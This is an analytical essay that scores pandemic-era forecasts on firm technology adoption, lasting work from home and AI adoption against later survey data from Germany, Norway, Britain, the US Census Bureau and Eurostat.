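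Of the Norwegian firms that introduced new technology, 85% named digital tools, 5% automation and 1% robots. A third introduced it only temporarily, and 29% sped up a permanent change they were already planning. The firms that sped up a planned change make up about 12% of all firms, whereas 38% postponed their technology plans. However, most adopters had not planned the technology at all, and for many the change was permanent. Barth and colleagues interpret this as the pandemic taking firms in new directions, which is closer to a change of plans than to an acceleration of existing ones.

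The British survey has a baseline that is difficult to use. *The business response to Covid-19 one year on* (Valero, Riom and Oliveira-Cunha, 2021) surveyed 425 firms, mostly through a business association. Three-quarters had adopted digital technology in the 16 months since March 2020, and about three-quarters had done so in the three years before. If all firms were equally likely to adopt something in any given month, 75% in three years would imply only about 46% in 16 months, so adoption would have sped up a lot.

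But if three-quarters of firms adopt something every year and the rest never do, the share is 75% over any period, and nothing has changed. The truth is probably in between, because Valero and colleagues found that firms that had adopted technology before the pandemic were more likely to do so again. Large firms were also overrepresented, and weighting the answers to reflect the British economy lowered the adoption rate. In the survey's first round, in July 2020, Riom and Valero (*The business response to Covid-19*) found that over 60% of 375 firms had adopted new technologies or management practices. Much of this adoption therefore happened within months, and the most common specific technology was for remote work.

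Almost any busy period will seem to have sped up adoption if we count the firms that bought technology without measuring how much the purchases mattered or how many firms would have made them anyway. Arntz and colleagues measured both, but they relied more heavily on managers' memories and judgement. Their narrow definition also gives little weight to cheap tools that changed how millions of people worked.

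### Whether firms adopt more technology in a slump

The forecasters of 2020 assumed that recessions speed up technological change, because reorganising costs less when orders are few. Economics Observatory calls this a "pit stop". The idea has some support, since spending on research and development in studies tends to hold up in recessions and sometimes rises. But when the future is uncertain, a firm that waits can avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. Falling sales also leave it with less cash to invest.

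In Germany, technology adoption fell, like ordinary investment. Lack of credit probably wasn't the reason, because the government gave firms generous support. In Norway, 55% of the firms that postponed technology blamed uncertainty, 63% the difficulty of making changes during the pandemic, and 55% late deliveries. The last two obstacles were partly specific to the lockdowns, so an ordinary recession might slow adoption less, but it also wouldn't give firms an urgent reason to buy remote-work tools.

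The German data show slight evidence of the pit-stop effect. Among firms that invested during the pandemic, but not because of it, the share of staff on short-time work was 11 to 17 percentage points higher than at similar firms. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some of them used the lull to install new technology. These firms were too few to affect the national figures.

This does not necessarily contradict Hershbein and Kahn's finding that American areas hit hardest by the Great Recession later adopted more computers. They compared places, and hard-hit areas can pull ahead of others while adoption slows everywhere. Campello, Graham and Harvey, whom Arntz and colleagues cite, found that more than half of firms cancelled or postponed planned investments in that recession. Hershbein and Kahn also followed firms for years into the recovery, while the German interviews ended about two years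 after the first lockdown. A later wave of restructuring is still possible, but the firms were not planning one in 2022. The evidence since then is indirect and does not suggest one either. Employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys reported almost no rise in machines' share of work between 2020 and 2023.

### The marks

| Claim | Outcome | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work tools and online contact with customers leap ahead | partly held | held | held |
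| Firms' technology adoption as a whole leaps ahead by years | failed | failed | failed |

The use of remote tools did leap within months, and the cause was obvious. McKinsey's claim scores only "partly held" on outcome because McKinsey measured the leap in years, a figure that depended on the choice of baseline, and because online shopping returned to near its expected path.

The marks for overall technology adoption rest mainly on German data up to mid-2022. In the Norwegian survey, almost as many firms postponed technology as introduced it, so a leap of several years is unlikely in Norway too. The failing mark on cause is the least certain, because the slowdown was no worse at the firms the pandemic hit hardest.

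## The forecasts that working from home would last

Economists who surveyed employers and workers forecast that people would keep using the laptops and cameras firms bought in 2020 to work from home after offices reopened. In May 2020 American employers expected working from home to be three times as common after the pandemic as before it, and Autor and Reynolds based their forecast about telepresence on that expectation. In April 2021 Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis forecast that it would be four times as common. They later estimated that Americans had settled at about three and a half times the pre-pandemic level.

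### Turning survey answers into a forecast

The employers' forecast came from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed questions almost 1,000 senior managers every month. In May 2020 David Altig and colleagues asked them what percentage of their full-time staff had worked from home in 2019 and what percentage they expected to do so after the pandemic. Managers sorted their staff into four groups, from those at home five full days a week to those rarely or never there. Multiplying the size of each group by the part of the week it spends at home, then adding the results, gives the remote-work share, which is the share of all paid full days worked from home.

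In the Atlanta Fed's *Firms Expect Working from Home to Triple* (2020), Altig and colleagues put the share of working days spent at home at 5.5% in 2019 and 16.6% after the pandemic. Managers expected 10% of staff to work from home all week and nearly 30% to do so at least one day a week. Fully remote staff account for 10 of the 16.6 points, so the nearly 20% of staff at home for only part of the week would average between one and a half and two days there. The managers' figure for 2019 was close to what workers had reported to the government in 2017–18, which suggests that they knew their own firms.

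Altig and colleagues compared these answers with an estimate by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman of the University of Chicago that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs from home. In May 2020, 40% of the people surveyed were working from home, about as many as that estimate allowed. The share of paid days worked from home was higher, at 61%, because a third of the people surveyed weren't working at all. That share was bound to fall once cooks and shop assistants went back to work.

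Barrero, Bloom and Davis asked workers instead of managers. Since May 2020 they have run the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 who earn more than a minimum amount. They asked how many full days a week each person's employer was planning for them to work at home in 2022 and later. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, then averaged the answers:

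$$\hat{W} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\, d_i/5}{\sum_i \omega_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of days planned for worker $i$, and $\omega_i$ is a weight that makes the sample match the workforce by age, sex, education and earnings. The average for July 2020 to March 2021 was 21.3%, which they rounded to 20%. Roughly half of employees could work from home, and the typical plan for them was two days out of five, which comes to a fifth of all days.

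Barrero and colleagues counted $d_i$ as zero when an employer planned only a day or two a month at home or had not raised the subject. They reasoned that employers wouldn't discuss remote work with people who couldn't do their jobs from home. But some employers that hadn't raised it may not have decided yet, in which case the method made the forecast too low.

The two forecasts moved in opposite directions as the pandemic went on. Barrero and colleagues raised theirs from 20% in October 2020 to 22% in the January 2021 draft of *Why Working From Home Will Stick*. By July, Davis (2021) was giving a range of 20% to 25%. In the Atlanta Fed's *WFH Onstage and Here to Stay* (2021), managers expected a remote-work share of 14.6% and had lowered the share of staff they expected to be fully remote from 10% to 6%.

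### Why the measures disagree

About 26% of paid days were worked from home in July 2026, according to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, found that headline estimates from different surveys ranged from about 15% to more than 35% for 2023 and 2024.

Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. In the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees in SWAA were fully remote, 26% split the week between home and the workplace, and 62% were always on site. A survey that counted everyone who worked at home at least some of the time would report 38%, one that counted only fully remote employees would report 12%, and one that measured the share of days worked at home would report a figure in between.

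Survey wording also affects the estimates. The American Community Survey, a large census survey, asks how people usually got to work, so someone who drives in one day a week should answer "car". The Current Population Survey, the official household survey, asks about telework "for pay", and at first it mentioned the pandemic when introducing the question. When Buckman and colleagues asked instead about work "for your job" and also counted work in cafés or friends' homes, the estimated share of hours worked remotely rose by 3 percentage points, or about 15%. When they compared similar workers and used similar measures, the range of 2024 estimates narrowed to between 18% and 28%.

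Ozimek and Carlson, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, suspect that SWAA overstates remote work because it recruits people online. In August 2023 the official survey found 19.5% of workers teleworking, while SWAA found 45.9% working remotely. Ozimek and Carlson noted that part of the gap arises because the two surveys cover different people. Barrero and colleagues, who run SWAA, accept that it may reach too many people who are comfortable with technology. They also wrote the forecast that SWAA is used to score, so an independent check is useful.

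In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official household survey, Americans worked 15.5% of their hours at home in 2025. For full-time workers, the share was 16.0%. In the American Time Use Survey, where people report everything they did over 24 hours, 19.8% of full workdays in 2023 were worked from home.

### How far off the forecasts were

The fairest test is to compare each forecast with later answers to the same survey, because the definitions and respondents are roughly the same. Managers in the Atlanta Fed survey reported a remote-work share of 20% in November 2024. For SWAA, the table uses the July 2026 figure of 26%. Errors are again percentages of the actual figure.

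| Forecast | Date | Share forecast | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | May 2020 | 16.6% | 20% | −17% |
| Managers | January 2021 | 14.6% | 20% | −27% |
| Workers' reports | October 2020 | 20% | 26% | −23% |
| Workers' reports | January 2021 | 22% | 26% | −15% |
| Workers' reports | April 2021 | 21.3% | 26% | −18% |
| Workers' reports | July 2021 | 20–25% | 26% | −23% to −4% |
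| Naive: back to 2019 (managers) | | 5.5% | 20% | −73% |
| Naive: January 2021 level stays (managers) | | 25% | 20% | +25% |
| Naive: March 2021 level stays (workers) | | 45% | 26% | +73% |

Every forecast was too low, but all of them were more accurate than assuming that people would return to their pre-pandemic habits. The forecasts based on workers' reports were also much more accurate than assuming that the level of early 2021 would last. The managers' January forecast was 27% too low, about as far off as assuming no change, which would have been 25% too high.

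The official household survey's figures reverse part of this conclusion. The managers' first forecast was 4% above the survey's 16.0% for full-time workers, while the 21.3% from workers' reports was 37% above its 15.5% for all workers. Buckman and colleagues argue that the official question understates remote work, and their experiment supports this, though three of the four researchers also wrote the 2021 forecast. The time-use figure lies between the two, 19% above the managers' first forecast and 7% below the workers' reports. The forecasters therefore got the scale right, but their forecasts were probably somewhat too low.

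The managers' forecast for fully remote staff became less accurate when they lowered it from 10% in May 2020 to 6% in January 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 10.5% of people at work in 2025 did all their hours at home. The mostly larger firms surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, expected too much remote work. Barrero and colleagues converted the firms' answers into a forecast that 24% of employees would work mainly from home a year after the pandemic. SWAA's figures could match that only if nearly half of today's hybrid workers spent most of the week at home.

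The forecasts were more accurate for some industries than for others. In January 2021 firms in business services, information, finance and insurance expected people to work 30.6% of days from home. That seems reasonable, since more than half of finance workers teleworked at least some of the time in mid-2026. But firms had also expected a marked rise in working from home in a group of sectors that included leisure and hospitality, where 7.7% of workers did any telework, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026). In hotels and restaurants, 3.9% did.

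Remote work has kept declining in Canada, where 17.4% of employees usually worked most of their hours at home in May 2025, the fourth yearly fall in a row, according to HRD's *How many workers are still working from home?*. By contrast, a global study in PNAS found that the rate among college-educated employees had stabilised since 2022, SQ Magazine reports. The forecasts covered only the United States, so Canada's decline does not count against them, but it shows that a high level after the lockdowns need not last.

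### The full return that did not happen

Some executives saw no benefit in remote work, including Reed Hastings, then head of Netflix, who said so in 2020. He gave no figure for the remote-work share and no date, so the simplest way to score the idea of a full return is to treat it as a forecast that the share would fall back to its 2019 level. That forecast was wrong by nearly three-quarters and did worst on every measure.

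The idea revived when Amazon and several other large firms ordered staff back to the office. In response, the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives about their plans in February 2025. Among firms with hybrid or remote workers, 12% planned such an order within a year, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. More than a quarter of the planned orders would let people work from home part of the week. Executives expected remote work to stay near 20% of paid days, HR Grapevine (2025) reported.

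The forecasts that working from home would last were about right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' telework rate, which counts anyone who did some paid work at home, fell from 23.7% in February 2025 to 21.5% in May. Because the rate also fell in the springs of 2023 and 2024, comparing each month with the same month a year earlier is a better way to judge the effect of return-to-office orders, such as President Trump's January 2025 instruction to federal agencies. From September 2025 to March 2026, the rate was 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points lower than a year earlier. By July 2026 it was level with the previous July, according to wfh.team's *22.2% of people at work teleworked for pay in July 2026* (2026).

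SWAA points to a slow decline in working from home among graduates. People with a four-year degree worked 37.2% of their days from home in 2022, 33.2% in 2025 and 30.8% in the first part of 2026. The orders may explain some of the latest drop, but the rate for this group has fallen every year since 2020. The monthly figures are also noisy. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) recorded 27.3% in December 2025 and 24.5% in January 2026, a larger change than the orders are likely to have caused.

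The share of full-time workers who did some of their job at home on an average day rose from 33.4% in 2024 to 34.9% in 2025, but the hours they spent working there kept falling from their 2021 peak, according to time-use survey data reported by SHRM, an association of human-resources managers.

Return-to-office orders at famous companies had little effect on the total amount of work done from home, partly because many firms do not enforce their rules. In *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View of Work from Home*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025) used a census survey of more than 150,000 firms. Employees worked from home one day a week on average, and firms expected the same in five years. Barrero and colleagues also found that 70% of firms did not check whether staff met their on-site requirements.

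The companies that issued the best-known return-to-office orders are mostly old. The Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future* names Amazon, AT&T and JPMorgan Chase, and notes that most large firms still allow some flexibility. Shibu (2026), in *Remote Work Is Making a Major Comeback*, describes a study of 8,000 American workers in which staff at firms founded after 2015 worked from home almost twice as often as those at firms founded before 1990. If that difference persists as firms age, remote work could grow even while older companies cut it back.

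### City centres and office buildings

Barrero and colleagues also forecast that commuters would spend less in city centres. Their calculation for Manhattan shows how. Workers there had spent an average of $288 a week near their workplaces, and employers planned for them to be at home for 35% of days. With 2.3 million more people commuting in than out and 50 working weeks a year, the loss is

$$288 \times 0.35 \times 50 \times 2.3 \text{ million} \approx \$12 \text{ billion},$$

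or 13% of Manhattan's taxable sales in 2019. The figure for San Francisco was 4.6%, and the headline forecast for major city centres was 5% to 10%.

The calculation counts all the planned days at home as new. Subtracting the 5% or so that people already worked from home lowers the Manhattan loss to about 11%. Barrero and colleagues also had to guess that Manhattan accounted for half of New York City's taxable sales. They left out people who live in Manhattan and travel downtown to work, which makes the estimated loss smaller.

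A fair test of this forecast would need separate records of what commuters spent near their offices and an estimate of what they would have spent without the pandemic. City sales totals can't be used to score it, because inflation, tourism and population changes have all affected them since 2019. National growth in restaurant sales doesn't show where customers eat.

Office use is easier to measure. Kastle Systems, which runs the door-entry systems of about 2,600 buildings, compares the number of people who swipe in with the number in early February 2020. Attendance levelled off at around 50% of that number in the second half of 2022 and was still 45% below it in December 2024. Offices were emptiest on Fridays. Placer, which counts mobile phones in office buildings, found a smaller drop of 28% in October 2024.

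Office attendance fell more than the early forecasts implied. Barrero et al. (2020) expected office workers to shift about a fifth of their workdays home. The comparison is rough because Kastle's buildings may not be typical, but even the drop Placer measured is larger than a fifth. The record office vacancies of 2024 also suggest a larger drop than forecast.

In 2020 remarks reposted by Slashdot, Bloom also expected city centres to decline in the long run, suburbs and rural areas to boom, and firms to move out of high-rise offices. The empty offices fit his forecast, but the partial return of residents to New York and San Francisco does not. Attendance figures do not show whether firms moved to low-rise buildings or just rented less space.

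### Why these forecasts did better

The forecasters of 2020 who expected robots and leaner staffing were predicting something that firms had yet to do. Remote work had already happened. Barrero and colleagues explain why that matters with a model of a firm that can run its business from the office or remotely. In simplified form, a firm switches to remote work only if

$$V_R - C > V_T,$$

where $V_R$ is what remote work is worth to the firm, $V_T$ is what office work is worth, and $C$ is the one-off cost of setting up remote work. Suppose that remote work would be worth \$60,000 more than office work but would cost \$100,000 to set up. The firm stays in the office. A lockdown then forces it to pay the \$100,000. When the lockdown ends, that money is gone either way, so the firm compares only $V_R$ with $V_T$ and keeps working remotely.

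Firms could also discover that they had misjudged $V_R$. Nearly six in ten people who worked from home said they were more productive than they had expected to be, and 14% said they were less so. Employers planned about 1.5 more days a week at home for workers whose productivity most exceeded their expectations than for those whose productivity fell furthest short. Workers were reporting their own productivity and may have overstated it, but employers and staff were making decisions based on this kind of evidence. Remote work is also worth more to a firm when its customers and suppliers are remote too, and in 2020 they all switched at the same time.

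The pandemic did not have the same effect on robots. Lockdowns did not force meatpacking plants to install cutting machines, so afterward most plants faced the same purchase cost as before and had learned nothing new about the machines. The replacement of toll collectors on the Pennsylvania Turnpike was an exception, but it fits the model because the operator had already run its cashless system at full scale.

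Remote work was also cheap to set up. Workers who tried it reported an average of \$561 of equipment, mostly paid for by employers, and 15 hours spent setting up and learning. They valued the option of working from home two or three days a week at about 7% of pay. A firm that orders everyone back for five days is therefore withdrawing a benefit, and risks losing staff to a firm that still offers it.

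Finally, the surveys asked about a decision that employers were already making and could carry out themselves. SWAA asked workers what their employer had planned for their own job over the following year or two. The World Economic Forum asked companies how much of their work machines would do in five years, and the answer depended on technology the companies did not yet have. Since mid-2022, the plans that workers report have closely matched the days they work from home.

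Even such plans can be unreliable. In January 2021, the managers had eight more months of experience than when they made their first forecast, but their new forecast was less accurate. One possible reason is that the pandemic lasted longer than they expected, so staff had more time to settle into new habits, which became harder to reverse.

The best evidence that the pandemic caused the lasting rise in working from home comes from Australia, where some states locked down for much longer than others. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025) compared office workers in three heavily locked-down states with similar workers elsewhere in *A New Equilibrium*. Through 2023, those from the locked-down states worked from home 43% more, an extra half a day a week, and longer lockdowns had larger effects. Their employers had cut office space and advertised more remote and hybrid jobs, and the workers had moved away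 from city centres.

That comparison measures the effect of longer lockdowns, so it leaves out any effect the pandemic had on both groups. For the United States, Barrero and colleagues estimate in a revised version of their paper that forced experimentation accounts for more than 90% of the rise in working from home since 2019, though the figure depends on their model. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. The jump equaled almost 40 years of growth at the old pace, and no other event of 2020 could plausibly have made so many people start working from home in a few weeks.

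### The marks

| Forecast | Outcome | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working from home stays at three to four times its old level | held | held | held |
| Staff return fully to the office | failed | failed | failed |
| Commuters spend 5–10% less in major city centres | cannot be scored | cannot be scored | cannot be scored |
| City centres decline and firms leave high-rise offices | partly held | cannot be scored | partly held |

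The first forecast scores "held" on outcome because the forecast and actual multiples are close and no measure shows a return to the 2019 level, although its level was probably too low. It also held on timing, since workers' answers were about 2022 and later and the share settled by about 2023. The forecast of a full return fails on cause because it assumed that people were at home only because of the virus. The last forecast has no timing mark because Bloom called the decline "longer-run" without giving a date.

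## The claim that the pandemic would speed up AI adoption

Employers could carry out their plans for remote work with laptops they already owned, but far fewer firms were using AI. In 2020 and 2021, consultancies and technology companies also surveyed executives about AI, and several concluded that COVID-19 had sped up its adoption. Official statistics show AI spreading quickly among firms only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

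### What executives reported

The accounting and consulting firm PwC made the firmest claim in its *2021 AI Predictions*, which drew on an October 2020 survey of 1,032 American business and technology executives. Of these, 52% said they had accelerated their approach to AI in the wake of the crisis, and 86% said AI would be a "mainstream technology" at their company in 2021.

McKinsey's own survey in June 2020 received nearly 2,400 responses, according to VentureBeat's *The state of machine learning in 2020*. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) found that a small group of respondents credited AI with at least 20% of their companies' operating profit, and that those companies planned to invest more in AI because of the pandemic. Wladawsky-Berger (2021), a former IBM executive, reported on his blog that 61% of these high-performing companies had increased their investment in AI during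 the crisis, compared with 25% of the others.

The employers who answered the Future of Jobs survey in 2020 also said which technologies they were likely to adopt by 2025. The World Economic Forum reported a "significant increase" in the number expecting to adopt AI, and said AI and robots were "slowly becoming a mainstay of work". The increase was over two years, so some of it may have come before the pandemic.

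KPMG's *Thriving in an AI World* (2021) said that the pandemic "drove businesses to embrace AI". KPMG had surveyed 950 decision makers at American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly half felt that their industry had embraced AI too quickly, yet 85% wanted their own organisation to go faster. It is hard to see how an industry could be moving too fast if most of its firms were moving too slowly, so some respondents may have been describing what they had read about their industry.

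IBM sells AI and had no reason to play down demand for it, but in *The future of hybrid cloud and AI is here* it called adoption "basically flat", with almost a third of companies using AI, much as in 2020. According to AIwire's *Global Business AI Adoption Flat in 2020, But Growth Expected to Rebound* (2021), IBM had surveyed 5,501 business decision makers and expected adoption to pick up during 2021 as the pandemic receded.

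### Counting firms and counting workers

PwC's respondents worked at companies that already used AI, according to PwC Australia's *Navigating the top 5 AI trends facing your business*, so the 52% is a share of existing users. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) cites an official estimate that 3.2% of American firms used AI in 2016–18. If half of those firms had sped up their plans, they would make up less than 2% of American firms, and the number of firms using AI might not have changed.

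The consultancies also mostly surveyed large companies, which are the most likely to use AI. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but about 50% of workers work for a firm that does. Both figures are correct, and a survey of large companies will produce a figure closer to the second.

Real economies show the same gap. The 3.2% of American firms that used AI in 2016–18 employed 12.6% of workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, calculated from Census Bureau data that 18% of firms used AI by the winter of 2025–26 and employed 32% of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, puts the share of workers at firms using AI at 78%, based on the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. Allen suggests that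 the Census Bureau's respondents may report only substantial uses of AI, and that senior managers may feel pressure to say their firms use it.

The consultancies' adoption rates therefore don't show how common AI use was in the economy as a whole. In McKinsey's June 2020 survey, 48% of respondents said their companies used some form of AI. A year later, 8% of European Union (EU) enterprises and 28% of large ones did, according to *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Determining whether adoption sped up requires comparing results from the same survey over time.

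### American firms before and after the pandemic

The US Census Bureau first measured AI use in its Annual Business Survey, which produced the estimate for 2016–18. It began asking about AI again in September 2023, in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Bonney and colleagues had no comprehensive official figures for the years in between, so any estimate of the pandemic's effect has to compare the two surveys.

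The first biweekly estimate was that 3.7% of firms used AI, and by February 2024 the share was 5.4%. These figures count firms that answered "do not know" as part of the total, whereas the 3.2% leaves them out. Leaving them out raises the February figure to 6.0%. If the same adjustment applies to September 2023, the share was then

$$3.7\% \times \frac{6.0}{5.4} \approx 4.1\%.$$

On this basis, the share of firms using AI rose by about 0.9 percentage points between 2016–18 and September 2023, or less than 0.2 points a year.

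The earlier survey also covered any use over three years, while the later one covered only the previous two weeks, which makes the earlier figure look high and the rise look small. Weighted by employment, AI use even appears to have fallen, from 12.6% to an average of 9.4% in late 2023 and early 2024, which is implausible. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact starting point. Even if no American firm had used AI at the end of 2018, the share would have risen by less than one percentage point a year to reach 4.1% by September 2023. In the year to September 2025, by Allen's figures, it rose by 3.9 points.

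The Census Bureau has changed its question twice since then. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Allen found that the wider wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so a chart that joins the two series makes the change in wording look like a jump in adoption.

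Since October 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change seems to have had little effect on the rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0%, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of the Census figures, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

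### Europe's flat years

Eurostat has asked enterprises with at least ten employees the same kind of question since 2021. The share using AI was 7.7% that year and 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Nearly all of the increase came after 2023. The share was 8.1% that year and 13.5% in 2024, according to the figures used in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

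The share of European firms using AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, according to Eurostat. If the pandemic had pushed many firms into AI, the projects they started in 2020 and 2021 should have been running by 2023, and the rise should have been larger. Eurostat's series starts too late to rule out a jump in 2020, but IBM's survey covers that year and found none.

Growth has continued since. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. Finland, at about 38% in 2025, was already well ahead of the EU average, so its level is weak evidence about the rest of Europe.

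### Where the trend breaks

The table compares the official series. The American figures for September 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the growth Allen reports.

| Place and period | Start | End | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016–18 to September 2023 | 3.2% | about 4.1% | under 0.2 |
| EU, 2021 to 2023 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 0.2 |
| EU, 2023 to 2024 | 8.1% | 13.5% | 5.4 |
| EU, 2024 to 2025 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 6.5 |
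| US, September 2023 to September 2024 | 3.7% | 5.7% | 2.0 |
| US, September 2024 to September 2025 | 5.7% | 9.6% | 3.9 |
| US, November 2025 to October 2026 (wider question) | 17.3% | 24.6% | 8.3 |

The trend break came between the 2023 and 2024 surveys in Europe, and later in the United States. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fitted two joined straight lines to the Census series, placing the join where the lines fit best. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the date exploratory, since a program that searches for the best break will nearly always find one. The last row of the table does not show a further break, because the wider question gives a higher starting level. Adoption grew proportionally faster under the old wording (68% in a year) than under the new one (just under 50%).

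AI adoption shows no break in 2020–22 in either the EU or the United States. The types of AI that firms adopted also suggest that ChatGPT and similar tools drove the later rise. A Eurostat release reposted by EU Reporter shows that the EU's jump in 2024 came mostly from software that handles language. The share of enterprises analysing text with AI rose by 4.0 percentage points to 6.9%, and the share generating text or speech rose by 3.3 points to 5.4%. In the United States, company payments for AI products jumped after ChatGPT's launch, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed.

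The delay is the weak point in this explanation. American firms' use of AI did not speed up until nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, and in March 2024 Bonney and colleagues wrote that generative AI had not yet led to an explosion of business use. Part of the delay probably came from the narrow survey question, since an employee who drafted letters with a chatbot did not count. The models also improved a lot in those two years, and companies needed time to approve them. None of this is evidence that the pandemic caused the speed-up.

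Arntz and colleagues' survey of German firms found that the pandemic did not shift those firms' investment towards cloud computing. This gives little support to a possible argument that the pandemic sped up AI adoption after a delay, by moving firms to cloud computing in 2020 and so making it easier for them to adopt AI in 2024.

The boom in new businesses is a better candidate. Young firms use AI more than old ones: in early 2024, 7.1% of firms up to five years old used it, compared with 2.8% of the oldest group. But the effect on the total is small. If the boom had raised young firms' share of all firms by five percentage points, at the expense of the oldest, AI use would have risen by

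$$0.05 \times (7.1 - 2.8) \approx 0.2 \text{ points}.$$

The pandemic also did not produce all of the new AI companies. Allen cites research showing a sudden jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch.

### Firms' plans and what they did

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has also asked firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Their answers can be checked against use six months later, a far better test of stated plans than anything the consultancies offered. The average error is

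$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (E_t - A_{t+6}),$$

where $E_t$ is the share of firms that in month $t$ expected to use AI within six months, $A_{t+6}$ is the share that used it six months later, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. A positive error means that firms expected too much.

The next table shows five such comparisons. Its last column gives the error of a naive forecast that AI use would not change.

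| Firms asked in | Used AI then | Expected to | Used AI later | Error of plans, points | Error of "no change", points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| January 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% | about 0 | about −2 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | 22% | 21.1% | +0.9 | −3.2 |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | at most 23% | 24.6% | −1.6 or lower | −4.8 |

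A few of these figures are approximate. The first two gaps are five and seven months instead of six, and the 7% for January 2025 is a linear interpolation between the September figures before and after it. For the last row, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives expectations of 20% to 23% between December and May. The table uses 23%.

Firms' plans overstated adoption by an average of 0.2 percentage points, which is almost no bias. Their average absolute error was about 0.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the naive forecast. Plans were less accurate than the naive forecast only in 2024, when adoption was nearly flat for half a year. The early errors were also large relative to adoption at the time. An error of 0.9 points equaled a sixth of the share of firms using AI in February 2024, but only 4% of that share by 2026.

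*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, makes a fuller comparison. It describes a learning curve in which adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, then close to expectations. The average gap was within two points but varied greatly between industries, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. For the end of 2025, TechInformed reports the economists' figures as over 20% expected and just over 21% actual. Firms' plans therefore look slightly too low by this measure but slightly too high in the table above, so even the direction of this small error depends on the method.

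The two questions also cover different periods. Firms say whether they expect to use AI at any point in the next six months, but they report actual use only for the past two weeks. A firm that tries a tool in March and drops it by June makes the plans look too optimistic, even though it did what it planned. This probably explains some of the +0.9s. It also makes the shortfall of 2026 more striking, because firms used AI more than they had planned to despite the shorter window for reporting use.

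A forecast of total AI use can also be accurate even when individual firms' forecasts are wrong. In the 2023–24 data, 22.9% of firms did not know whether they would use AI, over three times as many as said they would. About one in seven firms using AI did not expect to continue. If a modest share of the undecided firms adopted AI, they would outnumber the firms that expected to use it but did not, which may be what happened in 2026.

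Firms' plans to use AI were most useful when the trend changed. *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (December 2024), a U.S. Census Bureau paper, extended the trends since 2023 and found that firms with 250 or more employees would need another six years to reach 25% AI use, and the smallest firms about 15. In October 2026, 40.7% of the largest firms and 23.3% of the smallest used AI, though the survey's wider question accounts for much of the increase. Under the old wording, about 12% of the largest firms used AI in September 2025. Firms' expected use began to climb in August 2024, before actual use sped up in early 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group.

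Firms were much worse at predicting what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared early adopters' stated reasons for using AI in 2016–18 with what later happened in their industries. Where more adopters had wanted to automate workers' tasks, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The clearest link was that industries where more adopters had wanted to offer new goods or services later had faster productivity growth. The data cover whole industries, so they could miss effects inside the few firms that used AI at the time.

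This record comes from a Census survey that repeatedly asks about plans for the next six months and records what happened. PwC's respondents described how they had already changed their approach, and the World Economic Forum's looked five years ahead, so the Census results don't show whether either group's answers were accurate.

### The marks

| Claim | Outcome | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
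| The pandemic speeds up AI adoption across firms (KPMG and others) | held | failed | failed |
| Many more firms adopt AI by 2025 (World Economic Forum) | partly held | held | failed |
| Adoption picks up during 2021 as the pandemic recedes (IBM) | held | failed | failed |
| Companies already using AI speed up their plans (PwC, McKinsey) | cannot be scored | cannot be scored | cannot be scored |

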